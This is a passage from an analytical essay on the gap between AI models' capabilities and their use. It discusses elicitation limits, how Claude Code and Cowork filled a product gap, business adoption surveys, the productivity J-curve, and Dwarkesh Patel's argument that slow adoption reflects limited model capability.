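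A commenter also argues, tentatively, that the overhang could start growing again. If present elicitation methods would fail on a sufficiently advanced model, they may get gradually worse before they fail completely, and the people using them might not notice. None of the measurements so far tests this directly, but *The Elicitation Game* shows that prompting can fail completely on a model that has the ability.

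Another participant suggested the most practical test, which is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if people used every technique now known. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that they couldn't, at least with a simple scaffold and more tokens. On FrontierMath, the older models leveled off while the newer ones kept improving. On the simulated cyberattack, the oldest of the five models also leveled off within the budget, apparently at the limit of its ability, while the newest leveled off only at a high score. A fuller test would give an old model fine-tuning, better tools and several years of attention, but few people have a reason to do this once a better and cheaper model is available.

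## Known capabilities that no product offers

Showing that a model can do a task is usually much easier than making it usable by other people for that task. The building firm's bookkeeper can't run the engineer's script for matching invoices, and probably shouldn't, because it only works safely for the engineer. A product overhang builds up while nobody turns such scripts into products that people like the bookkeeper can use.

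### What a product adds to a model

A model on its own can't open the firm's invoices. Somebody has to paste them in and copy the answers back into the accounts. That is tolerable for one invoice, but for four hundred it is slower than checking by hand. A product connects the model to files and programs. *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (Shipper, 2026) reports the explanation that Anthropic's coding tool worked so well because it could use everything an engineer can use from a terminal, the window where programmers type commands.

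Even with access to a user's files, a model lacks context such as which files matter or that one supplier always rounds up. A new colleague learns these things in the first month, but a model starts each session without them, and a user who has to explain them every morning will soon give up. Early users of Claude Code wrote notes about their projects and had the model read them. According to Versolexis's machine transcript of an interview with Boris Cherny, who built the tool, his team turned this habit into a feature. The program now loads a file of such notes automatically.

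Permissions matter because an engineer can sensibly give a script unrestricted access to copies of old invoices, but not to the live accounts. If a firm can't grant limited access, it will grant none. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, engineers at the finance company Ramp describe giving their agents keys that can read data but not change it. Claude Code's tool for reading web pages was also restricted. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview with Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu, it would fetch a page only if the user had supplied the address or the address appeared on a page it had already fetched.

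Then there are mistakes. The engineer notices a wrong match and runs the script again, but the bookkeeper may notice only after the firm has paid a supplier twice. A product therefore needs ways to watch the model, stop it and undo what it did. Claude Code used to list every file the model read, because the model often opened the wrong one and the user had to catch it. The team shortened the list once this became rare. (Some users wanted the details back, so the team added a setting for them.)

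Some people will put up with an awkward interface if the ability behind it is good enough. Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal, and people have used it to recover wedding photographs from a corrupted hard drive and to monitor tomato plants. But most people with a corrupted hard drive would never install it.

Price can also keep a working tool out of ordinary use. Latent Space put the average cost of Claude Code in 2025 at $6 a day per active user, compared with $20 a month for Cursor, a popular code editor with AI built in. At that rate, twenty working days of Claude Code cost $120, six times as much as a month of Cursor. Cherny replied that making an expensive engineer 50% to 70% more productive is worth a lot. That may well be right for engineers, but the same argument doesn't apply to a bookkeeper who handles forty invoices a week.

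### Why the companies with the best models lacked products

In a July 2024 passage that Willison reposted, Narayanan complains that OpenAI and Anthropic long concentrated on models and neglected products. OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight months to release one for Android. He thinks Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake and put AI into everything in a panic, without asking which products would benefit.

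He blames the generality of language models. A chatbot will attempt any request, so its developers could believe they had already built a product for every purpose and didn't need to find out what people wanted. They left users to do the design work with prompts.

Cherny's recollections support the part about Anthropic. He told Platformer that the company at first didn't know whether it wanted to build products. When it did build them, it started with programmers. According to Fortune (2026), he explained that Anthropic offers new capabilities to technical users first so that it has a tested foundation before extending them to a wider audience. Some of the wait for everyone else was therefore deliberate. Narayanan had already noticed in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming more like ordinary product companies.

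A lab that judges its progress by benchmarks may not notice what its products lack. Narayanan's slides describe a "big gap between models and products" and give two reasons why testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. First, a model can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Second, a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what people take it to measure. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers spend a good deal of their time searching, summarizing and redacting documents, which the slides class as information processing rather than legal judgment. An exam score doesn't show whether a tool can open a client's files, or whether lawyers can check its summary faster than they could write one.

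To establish a product overhang, someone has to show a model doing the actual job. A good benchmark result and the lack of a product aren't enough. A model with a high exam score might be ready for legal work and lack only a product, or it might be unable to do the work at all.

### Claude Code in 2024

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, two months after Narayanan's complaint, on a small team that was looking for things to build. He remembers that the coding products of the time were all code editors or editor extensions, in which the model finished a line the programmer had started. The team felt there was a product overhang, because the model was "totally capable" of things that no existing product let it do.

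Cherny built his prototype to learn Anthropic's API, not to fill the gap. The API lets other people's software call Anthropic's models, and he spent a couple of days writing a small program for it. The program ran in a terminal so that he wouldn't have to design a screen. He then used an example from Anthropic's documentation to let the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands on his computer, and asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short program that looked up the answer in his music player. Cherny hadn't told it to do this and hadn't thought it could.

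Cherny's post about the result on Anthropic's internal chat got two reactions. But soon after he shared the prototype with his team, he found the engineer who sat opposite him using it to write code. Platformer reports that 20% of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal release on its first day, and its interviewer had read that half used it within five days. Cherny says that at the launch review in late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked at the usage chart and asked whether he was forcing engineers to use the tool, which he was not.

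Anthropic's engineers were unusually favorable customers because they knew how to use a terminal, used the tool for free, and could take any complaint straight to Cherny. Their enthusiasm is little evidence of how the public would have responded, but it is some evidence of what the product added. The prototype reached the model through the same public API that everyone else used, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more capable after the internal release than before it. If engineers could now give it new kinds of work, the new program was the reason.

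Cherny said in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that no one had built such a product yet. This is slightly overstated, because Latent Space says that Aider, another coding tool that runs in a terminal, had initial success before Claude Code and its rivals appeared. For any task that Aider already supported but programmers weren't using it for, the gap was an adoption overhang.

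### What the old model could do

In the same answer where he defines product overhang, Cherny says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not very good yet" and that "fancy autocomplete" was the best it could do. That doesn't quite fit with there being an overhang, because if the model could only finish lines of code, existing editors already offered everything it could do.

He told Y Combinator that the tool couldn't really code when he first built it, and that it wrote perhaps 10% of his code when Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. In a February 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Claude Code* (transcript on Versolexis), he put the share at 20% in February 2025, 30% in May and 100% in November. He also said that the tool wasn't a hit when it came out, that people took many months to understand what it was, and that the first turning point was the arrival of Claude Opus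 4 in May. In a December 2025 note, preserved by Willison (2025), he recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled even to write terminal commands correctly and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time.

The engineers who took up the prototype in 2024 mostly gave it smaller jobs. Cherny had it run Git, which tracks versions of code. Others used it to operate servers or to write unit tests, small checks on single pieces of a program, where a mistake does little harm. An editor that only finishes lines can't run commands, so the prototype let engineers use something the model could already do. This was a product overhang, but a modest one, because these jobs fell far short of writing all of someone's software.

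That came later and took better models, as Cherny had expected. He advises founders to build for the model that will exist in six months, and says Claude Code was such a bet. This is the reverse of a product overhang, because the product came before the model it was designed for. If the model usually fails at whole programming jobs, a product built for delegating them doesn't yet offer that capability in any useful sense.

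An earlier estimate suggests that Cherny now undersells the early models. In the Latent Space interview, not long after the public release, he and Wu estimated that Claude had written around 80% of Claude Code's own code, with a lot of human review. He later put Claude's share of his own code in May 2025 at 30%. The first figure covers a whole team's program and the second covers one engineer's output, and he said at the time of the interview that he preferred to do intricate restructuring by hand. But he was working on Claude Code, so these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points. If the earlier estimate is more accurate, the models of early 2025 could do much more than his recollections suggest, and later models deserve less of the credit.

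The growth figures don't show how much of Claude Code's growth came from better models. Orosz (2025), in *How Claude Code is built*, reports that usage grew more than tenfold in the three months after Anthropic made the tool generally available in May 2025. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, says that each new model improved the tool and brought in more users. The dates fit that explanation, but Opus 4 and general availability arrived in the same month. The program itself had also improved since February. It could now summarize long sessions automatically, and users could let it edit files and run tests without approving each step. Early users had also had three months to learn how it worked.

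### Swapping the model and the product

An experiment could separate these causes. Put the old model in the new product, put the new model in the old product, and compare both with the two pairings that people actually used. Here are invented results for a group of ordinary users working through a fixed list of jobs:

| Share of jobs completed | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
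| New model | 40% | 80% |

The first row measures the product overhang. The old model could have completed another 15% of the jobs if someone had built the better product earlier. The first column shows that the better model adds 20 points without any product work. These gains add up to 35 points, but the full improvement, from 20% to 80%, is 60 points. The other 25 points appear only when the new model and the new product are used together, and there is no single right way to divide them between the two.

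This is why people can argue for so long about whether the model or the product made something succeed. If you count the product first, it gets 15 of the 60 points and the model gets 45. If you count the model first, it gets 20 and the product gets 40. Averaging the two orders gives the product 27.5 points and the model 32.5, or nearly half each. At a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia in April 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code's success was roughly half model and half product. That could be true even if the product overhang he noticed in 2024 was only a quarter of the eventual gain, as it is in this example.

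Engineers tune a product for the model they expect to put in it, so an old model may do badly in this experiment just because nobody adjusted the new product's instructions for it. To measure the overhang fairly, a team would have to spend some time adapting the new product to the old model.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a recent version of Claude Code. The closest published comparison is on CORE-Bench, where switching from a research scaffold to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score but lowered the older Opus 4.1's. Anyone who had tested only Opus 4.1 would have concluded that Claude Code added nothing. But the benchmark doesn't measure how much a system helps a person at work, and no customer used the research scaffold.

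In *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Cherny suggests "shootouts" between a team that has Claude Code and a team that doesn't. A manager could use a shootout to decide whether to buy the tool, but it changes the model and the product at once, so it can't isolate the product's effect. Anthropic's own practice comes closer to doing that. According to Willison (2026), the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only those they keep using. If the model stays the same during the trial, this shows whether a feature is worth having with the current model, at least for Anthropic's employees.

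### How the gap closes and why new models reopen it

A product overhang can close quickly because the hard part, the model, already exists. Claude Cowork is a clearer case than Claude Code. For about six months, people had been going to great lengths to use Claude Code for work other than programming. In May 2025, Cherny found a data scientist at Anthropic analyzing data with it in a terminal, after working out how to install the necessary software. This showed that the agent could do the work and that some people wanted it badly enough to put up with the interface. A small team then put the same agent into Anthropic's desktop app in about ten days, with Claude Code writing the code. They ran it inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, and added protections against deleting files. Cherny says Cowork was an immediate hit, unlike Claude Code. About half of Anthropic's sales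 staff were already using Claude Code, by his estimate, and some began switching to Cowork because it was safer.

Smaller gaps can close overnight. Users kept asking Claude Code to plan a job without writing any code yet. Cherny noticed this late one Sunday and built a "plan mode", which adds one sentence to the prompt, in about half an hour. He released it the next morning.

Making a product safe for the public can take longer than building it. The prototype of Claude Code took a couple of days, but Anthropic used the tool internally for four or five months before releasing it publicly, partly because the company wasn't sure that this kind of agent was safe. A company with less at stake might have released it sooner, but not all of the delay was neglect.

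New models then reopen the gap by adding capabilities that existing products weren't built for. They also make some product work obsolete. Cherny estimates that building scaffolding around a model improves its performance by perhaps 10% to 20%, depending on the field, and that the next model usually wipes out the gain. He expects plan mode to become unnecessary. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, describes repeatedly removing scaffolding because newer models had made it unnecessary. He tries to build for what will be possible three to six months later.

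Better models don't replace every part of a product, however. A smarter model may not need a reminder to plan, but it still can't read a database until someone connects it, and the owner still has to decide what the model may change. This may be why a general tool such as Claude Code keeps up with new models fairly easily for engineers, who can make the connections themselves, while everyone else has to wait for someone to make them.

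Cherny thinks the gap is still open. "It's still the same feeling today," he told Platformer in 2026, adding that the model can do all these things and no product lets it. He didn't list these things, and he works for a company that sells the model, so this is a hunch from someone with a stake in it. The same interview includes a good example of what can be missing. Cherny tries out each new model, and he recently asked Cowork to arrange his travel, which it had previously done only passably. It worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels. The one mistake was a hotel at about $5,000 a night, which a simple spending limit would have prevented.

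## Products that organizations do not use, or use only shallowly

Switching on the invoice-matching feature in its accounting program could gain a building firm little unless several people also change how they work. If the office ignores the feature, habit may not be the only reason.

### Why a working tool may gain a firm little

Suppose the bookkeeper needs ten minutes to match an invoice and the program needs one. Over four hundred invoices, the program saves 60 hours, which is worth money only if the firm gives the bookkeeper other work or pays for fewer hours. Suppliers don't get paid sooner, because a matched invoice still waits a week for the site manager's signature. The firm could let the program approve small, clear matches and send the manager only the doubtful ones. But neither the bookkeeper nor the software company can make that change, because it involves deciding who may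 spend the firm's money.

The program also needs the delivery notes. If the foremen keep the notes in their vans until Friday, somebody has to persuade them to photograph each one when the bricks arrive, even though they don't benefit from doing it.

Then the bookkeeper has to learn which matches to distrust. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas points out that most controlled studies give people a narrow task, prompt them to use AI on it and often train them first. At work, people decide for themselves whether to use a tool, and they may choose a poor model or use it for the wrong job. Imas cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

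Somebody also has to answer for mistakes, and in some trades this is the hardest part of adopting AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) gives the example of authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. Researchers had rated a language model as able to at least double the speed of this task, and Anthropic agrees, but it has never observed anyone using its model Claude for it. Legal limits, the need for special software or a human check, and weaknesses in the model can all delay the use of AI for a task like this.

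One person can sometimes settle all of these matters. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor who runs two clinics with about 4,300 patients. Franke built custom chatbots that draft replies to patients from national guidelines, and then checks and personalizes each draft. This saves an estimated third of Franke's time. OpenAI chose this example, so it is no guide to the average clinic, but it shows why a small practice can move quickly. Franke uses the tool, runs the clinics and signs off on the replies, while a large hospital might split these roles among three departments.

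Researchers face the same problem when they give a tool to scattered individuals. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month randomized trial of Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, at 66 large firms. Licenses were scarce, and the median worker had only one close colleague with access. Such a worker can draft emails faster but can hardly change how the team holds meetings. A trial like this measures individual gains in an unchanged organization, which may be much smaller than the gains in a reorganized one.

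### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Economists' standard example of this kind of delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and moved into lighter, single-story factories laid out for the work. Much of the delay was reasonable, because the old factories still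 worked and it rarely paid to abandon one before it wore out.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why official statistics can make such a change look like a failure at first. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology has to develop new procedures and retrain people. National accounts record the wages for this work but mostly don't count its results as investment.

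A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who sell 100 units a year. One year, ten of them reorganize the firm instead, and it sells 90 units. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although those ten workers have built something the firm will use for years. Later, all 100 return to ordinary work and sell 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point, but this overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the earlier reorganization, which nobody recorded as capital. A graph of measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for such hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

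OpenAI's customer records loosely fit this account. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations manage centrally, with companies that hadn't. The median buyer had 2,934 employees and the median non-buyer 424. Buyers also tended to have spent more per employee on sales, management and administration up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Economists use that spending as a rough measure of how much a firm has invested in its own organization. The association weakens and loses statistical significance when technology firms and other research-heavy sectors are excluded. It may also exist because rich firms buy more of everything.

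A weakness of the J-curve as an explanation is that a worthwhile technology and a useless one look the same at the bottom of the curve. Evidence from organizations that have already made the effort can help distinguish them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to administrative records. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, many offered training, and both increased use. But two years after ChatGPT's release, the study could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. According to a summary of the study, the same was true of intensive users, early adopters and workplaces that had invested substantially.

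That counts against the expectation that training and encouragement would bring quick results. It doesn't refute the J-curve, because electric motors took four decades and these chatbots had had two years, nearly all of them before capable agents arrived. Pay and hours are also poor measures of output. Someone who finishes a report early may use the extra time to improve it or may do little, and payroll records show neither. A later version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reports that workers did see productivity benefits and that new AI-related tasks had become widespread, though these changes had not yet affected pay.

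### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many American businesses use AI range from about a fifth to more than three-quarters. In an April note, the Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys, and Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains why the results of three of them differed so much for the end of 2025. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a landscaper with ten employees counts as much as a large bank. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so if an executive at a bank with 40,000 employees says the bank uses AI somewhere, all 40,000 count toward the adoption estimate. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers about their own jobs.

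Payment data provide another estimate of adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites the finance company Ramp, which can see whether the businesses in its transaction data paid for any AI product in a given month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarizes Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, which is too broad because Ramp's customers are not a random sample. Reported adoption is higher still in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

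| Source | What counts as use | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Every firm equally | About 18% at the end of 2025, 25% by 1 November 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Generative AI for one's own job | Workers | About 41% at the end of 2025 |
| Ramp | Any payment for AI during the month | Businesses in Ramp's data | 55.9% in September 2026 |
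| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | Firms in four countries | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed | An executive says the firm uses AI | Firms, weighted by headcount | About 78% at the end of 2025 |

The Census series is the most useful for following change, but the Bureau has altered the question twice. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% had by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table from the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 17.3% just after that change and at 24.6% in early October 2026. The new wording therefore raised the share by about 7 percentage points, about as much as growth did over the next eleven months.

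The Bureau's latest change is to the name it uses for AI. Since 19 October, under an executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. Across six surveys up to early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use in May at nearly 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

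Most of this use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer Census questionnaire that asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. In 65% of firms where workers used generative AI, they used it for no more than three kinds of task, most often writing. About 117,000 businesses answered the questionnaire, a response rate of only about 10%, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The study also found that some workers used AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it, and that some firms had adopted it without their workers using it for their own tasks, so an executive's answer can overstate or understate workers' use.

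None of these surveys measures capability. People who cite them as evidence of an overhang assume, without saying so, that every business has work that an available product could do. Many businesses disagree. According to the Independent Tribune, about 63% of North Carolina businesses that don't plan to use AI in the next six months say that it isn't applicable to them, far more than mention a lack of knowledge or worries about privacy. A roofer who says this may be right that AI can't help with roofing but unaware that it could handle invoices. Another may have tried a product and found that it failed. Only the first is clearly part of an adoption overhang, but the survey records the same answer for both.

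### What Anthropic's exposure chart compares

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic tried to measure both the work AI could speed up and the work it is used for. The study's best-known figures are for computer and mathematical occupations, where language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work and Claude "covers" 33%. For office and administrative jobs, the theoretical figure is 90%.

The theoretical figures come from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database that lists what people do in around 800 occupations. Anthropic measures actual use from its own records of how people use Claude. A task that a model could in theory speed up counts as covered if there is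 enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person stays involved gets half. Anthropic then averages the results across each job's tasks, weighted by how much time each task takes.

Because of the half weight, the 33% could mean anything from Claude fully automating 33% of the work to Claude assisting people with 66% of it. If programmers used Claude as an assistant on every feasible task, the score would be about 47%, not 94%, and the chart would still show a large gap even though no capability was going unused.

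Anthropic has data only on its own customers, so a programmer who uses only ChatGPT or Gemini adds nothing to measured coverage. The measure is therefore too low, perhaps by a lot.

The 94% figure has a different weakness, because it rests on judgments about tasks rather than demonstrations. The ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. Some were probably too generous then, and others are surely too cautious now. A score of 0.5 also means the task needs software that may not exist yet. If nobody sells that software, the task is in the product overhang, but the chart doesn't distinguish it from a task with a good product that buyers are reluctant to adopt. The critic Alberto Romero thinks the gap may instead reflect the limits of AI (*Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*, 2026).

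Some evidence supports the ratings. Only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic matched to tasks was on tasks with a score of 0, which the raters thought infeasible. But this doesn't show whether Claude could do everything they thought feasible.

Coverage seems more informative about jobs than the theoretical ratings. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth between 2024 and 2034 are 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of additional coverage, but show no such relationship with the ratings alone. The relationship is slight, and these are only forecasts. Still, the level of coverage (75% for computer programmers, 67% for data entry keyers) is a better guide to which occupations AI is reaching than its distance from a theoretical maximum.

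### Power users and frontier firms

OpenAI's January report compares typical users with the heaviest ones. Among people who pay for the same $20-a-month Plus plan, the user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The heavy user sends more messages, and each message uses almost three times as much reasoning. OpenAI's employees average 15 times as much as the typical Plus user.

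Here "capability" means what enthusiasts do with a product, which isn't really a capability, and OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy for this reason. The ratio would fall if the heaviest users lost interest, though nobody would be better off, and it could stay at seven while everyone doubled their use. Some gap will always remain if people have different jobs, since someone who writes one difficult letter a month may already get everything they need.

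Token counts also measure effort rather than results. A user who asks a muddled question, gets a long wrong answer and tries again uses more tokens than one who asks clearly the first time.

In the same report, Plus users in the leading countries use three times as much reasoning on average as those in the lagging countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. OpenAI suggests one likely reason: the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so those who pay for it may be unusually keen users.

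The report's least-known figures come closest to showing a real adoption overhang. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These features worked, and employers had already paid for them. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the 19% may have no data to analyze. That is a fair objection for data analysis but less convincing for search, which nearly every office worker could use occasionally. The figures may also understate the problem, because someone who tried data analysis once, a year ago, counts as having used it.

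OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, compares firms instead of people. Each month OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. The June ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing. All these firms could buy the same models, so differences in availability explain little of the gap.

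But the tripling in five months probably owes as much to measuring output in tokens as to differences between the firms. By June, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of these customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output. Up to March, according to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT and similar tools had produced the overwhelming majority. An agent that edits files and runs tests writes far more than a chatbot answering a question, so firms that moved early to Codex would have pulled ahead on this measure even if both groups had gained equally from AI. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, an earlier edition with slightly different definitions, found that the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap. OpenAI concedes that a short answer can be valuable and a long one nearly worthless.

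Plugins link an agent to a firm's files and programs, and skills are reusable instructions for a job. Someone has to set these up and decide what the agent may see, so their use is a better sign of reorganized work than a token count is. In a typical firm, 9% of active users use plugins in a given week and 3% use skills. Even in frontier firms, the figures are only 21% and 19%. OpenAI cites its own staff, 95% of whom use plugins weekly, as proof of how much further other firms could go. That comparison is optimistic, because few other firms can ask the people who built the plugins for help.

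Customers do deepen their use over time. Firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 generated roughly four times as much output by March 2026. Use grew faster in early 2026 for old and new customers alike. This suggests a cause that reached every customer at once, most likely a better model or product, because firms simply learning at their own pace should have sped up at different times, depending on when they started. Some of the reluctance OpenAI saw in 2025 may therefore have been a sensible response to what it was selling then.

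Chatterji and colleagues also found that the heaviest users inside firms tend to be junior. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Message counts are a crude measure, since one question from an executive may matter more than many from a trainee. But the people who could redesign the work seem to have the least practice with the tool, and its heaviest users usually can't make such changes. Similarly, executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues about their firms' AI use averaged only 1.5 hours a week using it themselves.

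### Whether users are the bottleneck

The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* identifies the industry's story for the year as the claim that models are more capable than the people using them, and names OpenAI and Microsoft as its main proponents. The claim is convenient for both companies because it implies that a customer who sees no return should buy more, train the staff and be patient. heise online makes this objection to OpenAI's January report, adding that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI and that AI may not yet be ready for every job.

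The evidence that deeper use brings benefits is also weak. OpenAI relies on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing the size or origin of those companies. Enthusiasts are also likely both to try more features and to report larger savings, so the pattern would appear even if the extra features saved no time.

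Surveys by people who don't sell models are not much more encouraging so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Benaich, an AI investor, cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations used AI regularly but only 37% credited it with any increase in profit. One would expect these results partway down a J-curve, but also if the tools weren't very useful.

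OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) argues that organizations are now constrained mainly by readiness and implementation, rather than by the models or tools. OpenAI has an interest in this claim, but there is also evidence for it. Firms with access to the same models differ widely in how much they use them, even if token counts exaggerate the differences, and people have never opened some of the features that have been paid for. In *AI for self empowerment*, OpenAI adds that power users apply advanced tools to a wider range of tasks and so can produce more valuable work. This is plausible, though token counts can't prove it.

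OpenAI does not profit from every extra token either. A Plus subscriber who uses seven times as much reasoning pays the same $20 and costs more to serve. The company gains if heavy users renew or move to a more expensive plan, or if business customers buy more tokens. It therefore has a strong interest in people finding ChatGPT indispensable, and less interest in them using it wastefully.

OpenAI's plans fit less well with the idea that customers are the main problem. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, describes what the company would do about the overhang. ChatGPT would remember context over time and connect to the services people use, and businesses would get agents that complete work reliably and that they can manage and trust. All of these are changes to the product or the model. An office manager who wouldn't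 let an assistant handle the calendar without these changes was waiting for OpenAI to make them, but would have appeared in OpenAI's usage data as a shallow user.

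## Whether slow adoption really shows missing capability

OpenAI and Microsoft mostly attribute slow adoption to what customers have failed to do. The rival explanation is that customers are missing little, because the models can't do most of the work firms pay people for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls talk of slow economic diffusion outside coding "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

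### Patel's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy almost at once, and a human-level AI could do whatever they do.
2. Such an AI would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AIs had learned. A firm that hires a stranger may also get a bad one, while every copy of a tested model is the same.
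3. Firms hire people constantly despite the trouble, so they would spend trillions of dollars a year on an AI that could do the same work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions.
4. The AI labs' revenue is four orders of magnitude too low, which means by a factor of about 10,000.
5. Today's models are therefore nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

The point about immigrants comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes. Byrnes is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) as a system that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He says that no such system exists yet. In a reply to a commenter, he compares the arrival of such systems to population growth through birth or immigration, which raises both demand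 for almost every product and its production.

The comparison somewhat understates the delays immigrants face. A foreign doctor usually has to requalify before treating anyone, however good they are. Unlike an AI, immigrants can also hold a license, sign a contract and be sued. A firm that used a human-level AI would still need a person to answer for the AI's mistakes. Such an AI would probably spread much faster than electric motors did, but some of the delays would have nothing to do with its ability.

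Still, it is hard to deny that today's models fall short of human workers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't dispute it. Patel put the argument to him in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AGI hasn't arrived, and said that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed.

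But Patel also concludes that the models lack the capabilities needed for broad economic value, and this doesn't follow. A model can fall far short of an employee and still be able to do a third of the tasks in an office that never gives it any of them. The argument shows that a lot of work is beyond the models, but not how much of the remaining work people are neglecting to give them.

### Learning on the job

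Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are valuable. Laboratories prepare slides differently and new small tasks keep coming up, and people can handle these without anyone building a training program for each one.

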